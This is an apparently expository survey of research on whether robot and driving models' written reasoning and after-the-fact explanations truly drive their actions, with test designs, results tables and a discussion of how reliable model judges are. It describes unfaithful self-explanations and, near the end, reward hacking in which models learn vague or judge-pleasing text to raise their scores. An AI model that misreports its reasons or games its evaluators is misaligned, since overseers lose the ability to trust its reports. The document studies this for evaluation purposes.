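The first part, *E*, turns the camera image *o*, the robot's physical state *s* and the instruction *ℓ* into an internal signal *g* that guides the movement. The second part, *D*, includes a network called the action expert, which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements, *A*, while *g* stays fixed. The formulas include no path from the action expert's intermediate steps back to the part that processes language. A language model that answers the teacher can receive the camera images and a log of the movements,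 but these show only what the arm did.

According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), some models instead represent movements with entries in the language model's own vocabulary. The same network then produces both the words and the movements, so it could in principle have some self-knowledge about its movements, though that would need testing.

When a robot has a separate action expert, the relevant evidence depends on which part made the choice that the teacher asks about. If the language model's plan was "pick up the blue mug", the language model chose the mug, and the results on planted hints and self-explanation are relevant. If the plan was only "pick up a mug", the action expert chose which one, and the language model has to explain another model's decision, as the outside models did in Mayne and colleagues' comparison.

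Even a specific plan may not have determined what the robot did. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the images alone. A robot using such a model might fetch the blue mug because it always fetched a mug from that spot in training, regardless of the plan.

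Researchers can use the designs of the language-model tests on robots, but they can't use the percentages from those tests to estimate how faithful a robot's explanations are. For example, a gain of 30% on questions about heart disease doesn't show how well a robot explains why it reached for a mug.

### A test for one request

To test the answer "Because the red one was dirty", someone could go through these steps:

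1. Save everything that the robot used at the moment of choice, including the images, the position of its arm, the request, the plan and any reasoning text.
2. After the choice, ask the robot why in several separate copies of the conversation, and list every reason it gives. Asking earlier could affect the result, since Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a request for an explanation may change the decision.
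3. List other factors that might have mattered, such as the mugs' positions. Include a planted hint, for example a line in the robot's memory that the teacher used the blue mug yesterday.
4. Restore the saved moment 20 times and record which mug the robot would reach for. The arm doesn't have to move. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does something similar with instructions, by feeding a network its recorded inputs with a different instruction and comparing the movements it produces.
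5. Change one factor at a time and repeat the 20 runs. If no single change matters, try pairs.
6. Compare the factors that changed the choice with those in the robot's answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes this comparison for language models.
7. Find out which part of the robot chose. Change the images that go to the action expert while keeping the plan the same, then change the plan while keeping the images the same.
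8. Give the log and the video to an outside language model and ask it for an explanation. Then check whether people predict the robot's choices in new arrangements better with the robot's explanation than with the outsider's.

The results of steps 4 to 6 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Robot chooses the blue mug | In the robot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 | |
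| Somebody washes the red mug | 18 of 20 | Yes |
| The mugs trade places | 2 of 20 | No |
| The line about yesterday is gone | 19 of 20 | No |

This robot chooses by position, so its answer is unfaithful, even though the red mug was dirty and the robot had labelled it dirty in its log. If step 7 shows that the action expert made the choice, the language model could not look up the true reason. It could have said, "The red one was dirty, but I have no record that this affected my choice."

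If the robot had instead switched to the red mug once it was clean, the answer would have passed, even if the language model had only guessed. A correct guess would not show that the next answer is reliable, so the tester would have to repeat the procedure with other requests.

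## Whether a robot's actions depend on the reasoning it writes first

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before each movement. A teacher can read it while the robot works, and the robot can repeat it later if she asks for a reason. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning could affect the movement. Researchers have tested whether it does by cutting the text short, leaving it out or replacing it.

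### What the robot writes

The design goes back to Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started with OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement, and trained it to write six things first:

1. The task, in different words.
2. A plan with several steps.
3. The step to carry out now, with a short reason.
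4. The direction to move in, with a short reason.
5. The position of the gripper in the image.
6. The names and positions of the objects in view.

In one example, the instruction is to put a grey sponge on a yellow towel. The robot writes that it needs to reach the sponge first and that the sponge is below it, so it should move down.

The extra text makes the robot slower but more capable. OpenVLA outputs 7 tokens (the units a language model produces one at a time) per movement, while the new model outputs about 350. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 44% to 66% when the camera angle was familiar and from 30% to 64% when it was unfamiliar.

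Zawalski and colleagues used software to write the training text from recordings of people steering a robot arm. One model described each scene, another located the objects, and a program worked out from the recording which way the arm moved over the next four time steps. A large language model then received the instruction, the description and these movements, and wrote a plan and a short reason for each movement. These reasons are rationalizations, because the language model made them up after a person had already chosen the movements. A robot trained on them could still learn to use such sentences when it decides how to move.

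### Why coming first proves little

Let *c* be the camera image and the instruction, *t* the reasoning text and *a* the action. The model computes

*t* = *R*(*c*) and then *a* = *A*(*c*, *t*).

The action *a* depends on the text *t* if changing *t* changes *a* while the image and instruction *c* stay the same. Writing the text first doesn't guarantee this, because the model can still use the image and instruction when it computes the action. The text also adds no new information about the scene, since the model wrote it from the same image and instruction.

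Suppose the sponge is below the gripper. The robot may write "move down" because of where the sponge is, and move down for the same reason, without the words having any effect on the arm. The text and the movement would then agree every time. (Checks of such agreement have other uses, which the next section covers.)

Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their model could write one plan and follow another, though they found that the text often correlated strongly with the actions. In one failure, they asked for a screwdriver and the robot reached for a hammer, which it had labelled as a screwdriver in its text. The wrong label may have caused the mistake, or the network may have confused the two tools when it processed the image, which could have produced both the label and the movement.

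### Cutting the text short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured dependence by forcing the robot to act before it had finished writing. If the full text has *N* parts and leads to the action *A*, and *A*ᵢ is the action the robot chooses after only the first *i* parts, their score is

AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. If the robot would move 4 units right and 1 down after the full text, but 3 right and 2 down after only two parts of it, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. A high score means that the rest of the text, or at least its presence, changes the action. The test repeats a decision with something missing, as Debrief did when it removed facts from a remembered scene.

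Duan and colleagues applied the test to simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of exercises for robot arms. The score was notably low when the robot had written no reasoning, so it would have made a similar movement without any. They suggest this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, which never needed text to act.

If each part of the text supplied something the robot needed, the score should be highest at the start and fall as the text grows. The low score at the start suggests that some of the higher scores later come from the interruption itself. Duan and colleagues had trained the robot only with complete texts, so stopping the text halfway gave it an input unlike any in its training. The score also depends only on the size of a difference, although a small difference may determine whether the gripper closes on a cup or beside it.

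The main aim of *Fast ECoT* was speed. The original method took about 5 seconds per step in simulation, and Duan and colleagues reduced this to 2.2 seconds by reusing text from the previous step and writing the parts in parallel. A third version took 0.7 seconds because it moves without waiting for the new text, so a teacher watching it may be reading about a scene that has already changed. The 2.2-second version scored about as high as the original on most parts of the text. The 0.7-second version generally scored lower, though it succeeded in 77.5% of trials, compared with 70.3% for the original.

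### Leaving the text out

Training on reasoning text might improve a robot's performance because the robot uses the text when it acts, or because learning to write it improves the rest of the network. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) compared these possibilities in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They trained one policy with reasoning left out of some examples, so that it could act with or without writing any. They trained another to write reasoning, then trained it further on actions alone. They also gave some policies meaningless filler tokens to test whether extra computation alone would help.

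The table shows average success on LIBERO-90's 90 simulated tasks, including harder versions with moved and added objects, and on tasks with a real robot arm.

| Policy | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on reasoning text | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Writes reasoning before acting | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, skips it when acting | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Learned to write reasoning, then trained only to act | 72.8% | 69.4% |
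| Filler tokens instead of reasoning | 63.4–63.9% | Not tested |

In simulation, skipping the text barely reduced performance, so nearly all the benefit came from training. Chen and colleagues think this is because LIBERO-90 has so few tasks that the model can memorize the reasoning for each one. On the more varied real tasks, the policies that wrote nothing did 8 and 17 percentage points worse than the one that wrote its reasoning. Without the text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The paper also includes successful attempts in which the text had wrong or invented details.

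Lu, You and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *TacitVLA*. In their models, a separate action expert produces the movements. They trained two versions on the same data, but blocked one version's action expert from accessing the reasoning for the current movement. A third version had no training on reasoning. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of LIBERO, the version with access succeeded in 73.5% of trials, the blocked version in 72.9% and the one without reasoning in 67.6%. In a driving simulator, their scores were 52.3%, 52.5% and 46.4%, in the same order.

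Lu and colleagues suggest that the blocked version could still write its reasoning while it moves, for people to read. A teacher would see sensible reasoning beside successful movements, although the design prevents that reasoning from influencing the movements it accompanies. The reasoning could still be informative, because the network computes it and the movements from the same internal representation, but it would not be what Foutter and colleagues call mechanistically faithful.

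Text from earlier steps can affect a robot's actions much more. On tasks that require memory, Lu and colleagues' robots added each completed or attempted step to a running list, which the action expert could read from then on. In one task, the robot had to press a button a set number of times, and only the list recorded how many presses it had made. Both versions with a list succeeded in about 74% of trials, while the version without one succeeded in 7.7%. If a teacher asks such a robot why it stopped pressing and it answers, "Because I have pressed it three times", that explanation may well be faithful if the list recorded three presses.

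These results measure how well robots perform, so they can't show how any one robot decides. The version with access to its text may use it and still do no better than the blocked version, if the blocked version succeeds as often by another method. To find out whether a robot uses its text, someone has to change the text and observe what the robot does.

### Replacing the text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning every ten time steps. The reasoning mentions the objects in view and the next thing to do, and the model then outputs ten short movements.

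They needed tasks in which the robot couldn't work out the goal from the image, so they used LIBERO-Goal. Its ten tasks all take place in one scene with a cabinet, a stove, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and some cream cheese. The robot may have to turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the bowl on the plate. The opening image fits all ten goals equally well, so the robot can learn which one to pursue only from words.

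In the other three parts of LIBERO, the robot depends less on words to know what to do. In one, it always puts an object in a basket, and the instruction only specifies which object. In another, it always puts a bowl on a plate, and has to choose between two identical bowls. In the third, most scenes have only one task, so a robot could succeed while ignoring its text. Earlier measurements fit this pattern. Wrong object names in the text lowered the success rate by 19.3 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three sets.

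Trinh and colleagues created a conflict by using a program to replace each object name with another from a fixed list. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied this swap in four conditions, each with 600 episodes (10 tasks, 3 random seeds, and 20 episodes for each combination of task and seed).

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success | Below normal |
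|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Written by the robot as usual | 97.3% | |
| Right | Wrong object names swapped in | 76.5% | 20.8 points |
| Wrong | Written by the robot from the wrong instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 points |
| Wrong | Taken from the right instruction | 59.3% | 38.0 points |

The last two rows are the main test. In both, the robot received the same wrong instruction and started from the same positions. In the last row, the researchers also ran the model separately on the current image and the right instruction, kept the reasoning it wrote, and discarded its movements. They then gave this reasoning to the robot along with the wrong instruction, so the right goal could affect the arm's movements only through the text.

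Success rose by 47.8 points, which is 56% of the drop the wrong instruction had caused, and it rose on all ten tasks. If the text made no difference and each task were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would rise about once in 1,024 tries. DeepThinkVLA's movements therefore depend on what its reasoning text contains, at least in this setting.

The dependence was weaker than Trinh and colleagues had expected. Before the run, they predicted that the right text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success stayed 38.0 points below. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the arm directly, and the contradiction between the instruction and the reasoning may also have caused confusion. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning, which could have affected the result. As a check, the researchers reinserted the robot's own text at one moment.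 The first movement changed only slightly, but they did not measure the effect on success.

Another limit is that the experiment removed incorrect text and supplied correct text at the same time. Running the robot with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would show how much each change contributed.

The 20.8-point drop caused by wrong names may understate how much the robot can follow its text, because many of the swapped names belong to objects that were not in the scene. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes in which the robot had to turn on the stove. In three, the text mentioned an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text mentioned the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot moved toward it and failed the task. Five episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the robot ignores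 wrong text more easily when the object it names is absent.

### Two sources for the same goal

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Both right | Only the text wrong | Both wrong | Only the instruction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on the stove | 100% | 60% | 3% | 90% |
| Placing the bowl on the cabinet | 97% | 98% | 0% | 72% |
| Placing the wine bottle on its rack | 92% | 53% | 0% | 10% |

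For the bowl and the cabinet, wrong text did no harm when the instruction was right, but right text raised success from zero to 72% when the instruction was wrong. The robot could often find the goal from either source, just as either rule was enough for the block that was scratched as well as small and red. The first test alone would have suggested that the robot ignores its text.

This also helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues' finding. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, but kept the instruction correct. They used LIBERO-Plus, which covers all four sets of tasks. In the same 100 episodes, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 87% with text naming the wrong objects, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically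 significant, though with so few episodes the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

The robot still had the correct instruction, and in most of LIBERO the scene also helps guide it, so one would expect a small effect. Replacing or removing the text did affect details of the movement, changing about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but the changes did not match the new text.

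Karnik and colleagues also compared the robot's stated intentions with its gripper's movements in a larger set of episodes. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly during the next ten movements in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. A still gripper is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because the robot may write "grasp the pot" while its arm is still on the way there. Opposite movements are stronger evidence, and when the robot wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

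Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, responded much better to corrections to its written reasoning. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight, and it kept driving. When the text instead mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, it slowed down. Karnik and colleagues then used a second model to steer Alpamayo's reasoning away from mistakes as it wrote. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

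How much a robot depends on the reasoning it writes varies with the model, the task and what other information it has. More dependence isn't always better. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that reasoning text strongly influences decisions when the model has to use it to choose an action, but that it can make stronger models perform worse.

### Correcting the robot through its text

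If a robot uses its reasoning text, a teacher can change what it does by changing that text. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on their hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an unfamiliar object. On its own, the robot succeeded 32% of the time. A person could then interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

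This is good evidence that people can correct a robot through such text, because the remark could affect the arm's movements only through the rewritten reasoning. The person didn't have to edit pixel coordinates or understand the format. It is weaker evidence of how faithful the robot's own text was, because the person often supplied information that the robot lacked and chose the best moment to do so. At the right moment, "release the mushroom now!" helps whatever the robot had written before.

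Zawalski and colleagues also let a person correct OpenVLA and a larger model, RT-2-X, neither of which writes reasoning. For these models, ChatGPT added the person's correction to the instruction, and it helped them less than it helped the model that writes reasoning. This suggests that corrections work better in the reasoning than in the instruction, but the models also differed in other ways. A better test would give the same robot the same correction, once in its reasoning and once in its instruction.

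Such a correction lasts only five steps and doesn't change the network's weights, so the robot may look for the screwdriver in the wrong corner again the next day. To retain the correction, the robot would have to store the remark or train on it, as Chen and Zhou's robot did with its teacher's instructions.

### Reading text that matters only partly

Suppose a teacher asks for the blue mug, and the robot writes that it will move to the red one. She has good reason to stop it. If its actions depend on the text, it may be about to pick up the wrong mug. Even if they don't, the network that wrote the text may have confused the mugs.

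Correct text is less reassuring, because in Trinh and colleagues' last condition the robot failed in about 41% of episodes even though its text contained the right goal in every one. The wrong instruction in that condition was artificial, but a robot in a kitchen could mishear its teacher and then guess from the scene what she probably wanted. She would read the right plan but might see the robot do something else. If she concluded that it had understood her but was clumsy, she would practise grasping with it when the problem was that it had misheard her.

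The teacher also can't assume that every part of the text matters equally. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues had a model generate reasoning with different parts left out, and favoured the versions that made the demonstrator's action easier to predict. On LIBERO-90, short movement commands, the gripper's position and the current step were kept most often. The method tended to drop sentences explaining why the robot should take that step or move that way, and only about 20% of the selected texts listed visible objects. A robot trained on the selected texts wrote half as much as one that wrote every part, and succeeded more often.

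This shows which parts help to predict a good action, though a part may not help simply because another part already contains the same information. But the dropped sentences are the ones that tell the teacher why the robot acts. "Move down" may well affect the arm, while "because the sponge is below" may be there only because the training data had a reason in that place. A teacher can therefore trust the text more about what the robot will do next than about why. She can check the stated action by watching the robot, and the stated reason by moving the sponge and seeing whether the robot still goes down.

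### Reasoning that nobody can read

Writing out its reasoning takes a robot time, and it may learn to reason without words. Several models from 2026 still reason before acting, but they do it in lists of numbers inside the network. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) describes a model that turns written reasoning into such internal states and produces no text when it runs. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar state as the model's internal computation "rather than an explicit textual plan". Its model reuses states that led to success.

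Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, give a motive other than speed for reasoning without text. They argue that language is too coarse to control movement. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many short bursts of movement, so it gives little guidance about the one the robot needs now, and words are poor at conveying exact positions and forces. Their model instead produces a small set of "continuous thoughts" that it never turns into text. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements using the same thoughts, which tests whether they are useful to a network other than the one that produced them.

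On a test with changed objects, positions, wording and tasks, the model averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a widely used model. Wu and colleagues report that its subtask success was also higher than π0.5's on two real robots, by 40.4% on one and 26.3% on the other. They left out some connections that would have let the network produce movements without using the thoughts. The movements may therefore depend on these thoughts more than DeepThinkVLA's depend on its text, but a teacher can't read the thoughts.

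With such a robot, she couldn't spot a mislabelled screwdriver before the arm reached the hammer. She also couldn't correct the robot's reasoning in words, as the people in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment did. If she asked for a reason, a language model would have to write one afterwards, with the problems that involves.

Researchers would also lose a convenient test. Trinh and colleagues could replace "stove" with "cream cheese box" because they knew what both meant. To do the same with internal states, researchers would first have to find the numbers that represent the stove and then overwrite them, as Geiger and colleagues did in a network whose weights they had set by hand.

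The loss is smaller for robots whose text had little effect on their movements. The teacher would lose some warnings, but also some explanations that were never the robot's actual reasons for acting. She could still swap the mugs and watch which one it picks up, or have the robot rerun its decision with a changed image, because neither test requires it to reason in words.

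## Whether the stated reasons agree with the scene and the action

Researchers can also check whether what a robot writes agrees with what it sees and does. They call this agreement consistency. The check requires only a recording, so they can run it on thousands of decisions. A robot with a simulator can run the check before it moves.

### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied a simulated robot arm that writes a plan before it acts. The robot might write that it needs to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese instead. The researchers call this mismatch between the written plan and the outcome of the movements a faithfulness gap. On familiar tasks, one version of the robot wrote a correct plan every time, and most of its failures came from the movements.

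Their method, SEAL, narrows the gap without retraining the robot:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and images of the outcome, and judges whether the outcome fulfils the step.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

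The table shows average success rates for the robot with the most training data.

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in new ways | 81% | 91% |
| Added or replaced objects | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL can only choose among the movements that the robot generates. If each movement independently has a probability *p* of fitting the plan, the chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 89% for *p* = 0.2 and 18% for *p* = 0.02. With the least training data, SEAL did not help on new combinations of tasks (16%, versus 18% without it).

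The gains may also be hard to reproduce in a real kitchen. SEAL rehearsed each movement in a copy of the simulated world it was tested in, then continued from the copy where the movement had succeeded, so the robot in effect had up to ten attempts at every step. A real robot would have to predict the outcomes with a learned model, which would sometimes be wrong. The results also don't show how much the written plan contributed, because a judge that received only the user's instruction might have rejected the cream cheese too.

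Choosing a movement to fit the text makes the text faithful on the causal reading, because the robot's choice then depends on the text. Suppose six of the ten candidates pick up the soup and four pick up the cream cheese. The robot takes whichever one the plan names. The network that generated the candidates may not have used the plan, but the selection step does, so "I picked it up because that was the next step in my plan" is a faithful explanation on this reading.

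SEAL covers only what the plan tells the robot to do. If the robot added "because the soup is closest", SEAL would not test that reason, and the robot would make the same selection even if the soup were at the far end of the table. SEAL also makes the robot carry out mistaken plans more reliably, though this may still help a teacher, who can read the plan and stop the robot in time.

### Five pairs to check

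Foutter and colleagues, who distinguished behavioral from mechanistic faithfulness, check more than the plan and its outcome. Their test bed is driving. From a camera image, their model writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it will do, and a manoeuvre such as "yield, keep lane". It then outputs a path of 24 points for the next six seconds. They check five pairs:

- Image and description: does the image show what the model describes?
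- Description and justification: does the described scene support the justification?
- Justification and manoeuvre: does the justification call for this manoeuvre?
- Manoeuvre and path: does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- Justification and path: does the car move as the justification claims, for instance by slowing down?

Each check gives 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. The overall consistency of an output is the product

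*C* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅,

so a single disagreement makes it 0.

Under certain assumptions, an output with *C* = 0 can't be causally faithful:

1. Suppose the output is causally faithful. For each of the five pairs, the model then used the first part to produce the second.
2. Suppose also that the model perceived the scene correctly and used words in their ordinary sense.
3. A part produced in this way agrees with the part it came from.
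4. All five checks therefore give 1, and *C* = 1.
5. So if *C* = 0, either the output is not causally faithful or one of the assumptions in step 2 is false.

Both assumptions matter. For example, the household robot that mistook a plastic cup for glass would get *C* = 0 for its faithful answer, "Because it is glass". A car that went right whenever its text said "left" would contradict the text, even though its actions depended completely on it.

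The converse fails even if both assumptions hold. Suppose the same robot writes that the cup is clean, that clean cups belong on the top shelf, and that it will put the cup there, and then does so. Every pair agrees, so *C* = 1. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the robot chose the shelf because of its glass label and never used the cup's cleanliness. This answer therefore scores higher than the faithful one in the same kitchen, for which *C* = 0.

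### Agreement without dependence

Real robots also produce plans that fit their movements but hardly affect them. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested a robot arm whose plan consists of target positions instead of words. Erasing a target changed the movement only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did, and the robot succeeded about as often as before. After they fed the target directly into every layer of the network that produces movements, erasing it lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.

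Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured agreement and dependence in the same driving models. They measured agreement by counting how often a car that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. They measured dependence by changing the announced decision in three ways, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and checking how much more the path shifted than it did after a paraphrase. The last column compares this shift with the effect of blanking the cameras.

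| Model and data | Path went the announced way | Effect of changing the decision, relative to blank cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 0.5–8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 1–10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 2–15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 14–19% |

AutoVLA's path barely responded to the actions stated in its text, while Alpamayo 1.5's path responded more. Yet AutoVLA would seem much more faithful than Alpamayo if they were judged by agreement alone.

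Alpamayo's agreement is probably higher than the table suggests, because Manalu and colleagues determined the direction from where the path ended, which can mislead when the road curves. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin. Its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading, but the lane itself curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as planned. People also checked 100 of the model's texts that were sound descriptions of what to do, and found that the path carried out 74 of them.

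### Training a model to agree with itself

Foutter and colleagues first trained their driving model on recorded drives with explanations that Google's Gemini had written. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for a scene and training favours those with higher rewards. They compared several rewards:

- Accuracy alone, meaning a small average distance between the planned path and the recorded one.
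- A score from 0 to 5 from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, for how well the output matched a reference explanation and path.
- Accuracy combined with a score from Pinocchio, a critic they had trained to judge the five pairs.

Pinocchio was trained on 40,000 examples. Some contained a part from another scene, and some contained a subtle contradiction written by Gemini. Pinocchio estimates the probability that each pair agrees, and the reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Five pairs at 0.9 give 5 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.01, the total drops to about −5.03, so four good pairs can't make up for one contradiction.

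The table shows the results for about 20,000 scenes on German roads, after training on American ones.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Accuracy alone | Model judge | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
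| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five pairs | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average error of the path | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Rewarding accuracy alone raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, mostly because the path matched the words more often. If a car announces a sensible plan, driving more accurately makes it more likely to follow that plan. Pinocchio raised consistency by another 18 points, with an average error only about 4% larger. Its advantage over the model judge came entirely from the two pairs that involve the path, while the judge did better on the two that depend on the scene. On American roads, Pinocchio's overall lead shrank to 2.4 points.

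Another reward in the study targeted the path's dependence on the text more directly: it was higher when the model's own text made its path more probable than text written for a different manoeuvre did. Overall consistency with this reward was 43.9%, hardly more than with rewarding accuracy alone, so training for dependence did little for agreement. The rise to 61.4% is evidence only of better agreement, since there is no reason to assume that training for agreement does much to increase dependence.

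Gemini also wrote the explanations that the driving model first imitated, labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from, and judged the final results. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect tendencies of Gemini's that people would not share.

### Sixty-six altered scenes

Foutter and colleagues also ran a test that intervened on the scene, using Gemini to add a hazard to 66 camera images, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output with its output for the original image. It judged whether the text identified the hazard and gave a suitable reaction, whether the path changed in response, and whether the text, path and hazard were consistent with one another.

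| Model | Text | Path | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the model judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The best joint score, 7.6%, is five scenes out of 66, and the other scores are about three scenes each. A difference of two scenes is too small to show that training with Pinocchio helps with rare hazards. The low scores are still informative, because the same Pinocchio-trained model had an overall consistency of 61.4% on ordinary roads. The added hazards were artificial images, which none of the models had seen in training, so the scores may exaggerate how badly the models would do with a real fire.

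The Pinocchio-trained model's path reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12. The separate columns also show this difference, which a consistency check would miss. So in at least nine scenes, the path earned full marks but the text did not. If the hazard caused the path to change in those scenes, the text left out or misdescribed an important reason for the change.

Manalu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they erased an object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck. The model no longer mentioned the object, but its new path did not always match the manoeuvre it now announced.

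### How reliable the judge is

A person can't read 20,000 explanations, so these measures use models as judges. To test Gemini as a judge, Foutter and colleagues had four people check 100 outputs. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair, excluding two-to-two ties.

High agreement can be misleading when most outputs pass, because a judge that approved everything would also agree with people most of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that this inflated the apparent reliability of language-model judges. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

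κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

For the description and justification, the weakest pair, *p* is 0.868 and κ is 0.523, so *e* is about 0.72, meaning that random verdicts would have matched in about 72% of cases. Gemini's average κ with individual people on this pair, rather than with the majority, was 0.385, while people's average with each other was 0.526. For the justification and manoeuvre, the strongest pair, Gemini's κ with the majority was 0.832.

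Foutter and colleagues define the weakest pair as a comparison between the description and the justification, but their printed instructions have Gemini compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. The model would therefore pass this check if it described a clear road and then justified braking with a cyclist who is in the image, even though the justification doesn't follow from the description.

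A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it receives. Yu and colleagues tested whether four models could find the 26 mismatches among the 100 sound texts. With only the path's coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 and raised 15 false alarms. When it also received the car's position relative to the lane, it found 21 and raised only 4. The other three judges improved too, and a small model with the lane information did better overall than Opus without it.

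The evidence for robot arms is thinner. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that in 78 of 100 real video clips, GPT-5 agreed with people on whether the robot had succeeded. Half the clips showed successes, so chance agreement was 50% and kappa was 0.56. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble judging whether a gripper was touching an object and whether an object hidden from view was in the right place.

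### Better agreement or better-sounding text

Once a judge's verdict becomes a reward, a model can increase its reward by changing its actions, its text or both, so it may learn to write text that the judge rates highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study of language models, found that a fairly small model trained against a judge can discover patterns that get favorable verdicts from much stronger judges. More generally, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if an evaluator rewards plausible reasoning, a model learns to produce it whether or not it matches the model's computation.

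Foutter and colleagues instruct Gemini to accept a justification that is too vague to make any specific claim about the movement. For example, "Proceed with care given the traffic ahead" would agree with almost any path. A driving model could therefore improve its score by making its explanations less informative. The published averages can't show whether this happened, but a tester could check by counting specific claims before and after training, or by measuring how well people predict the path from the text alone.

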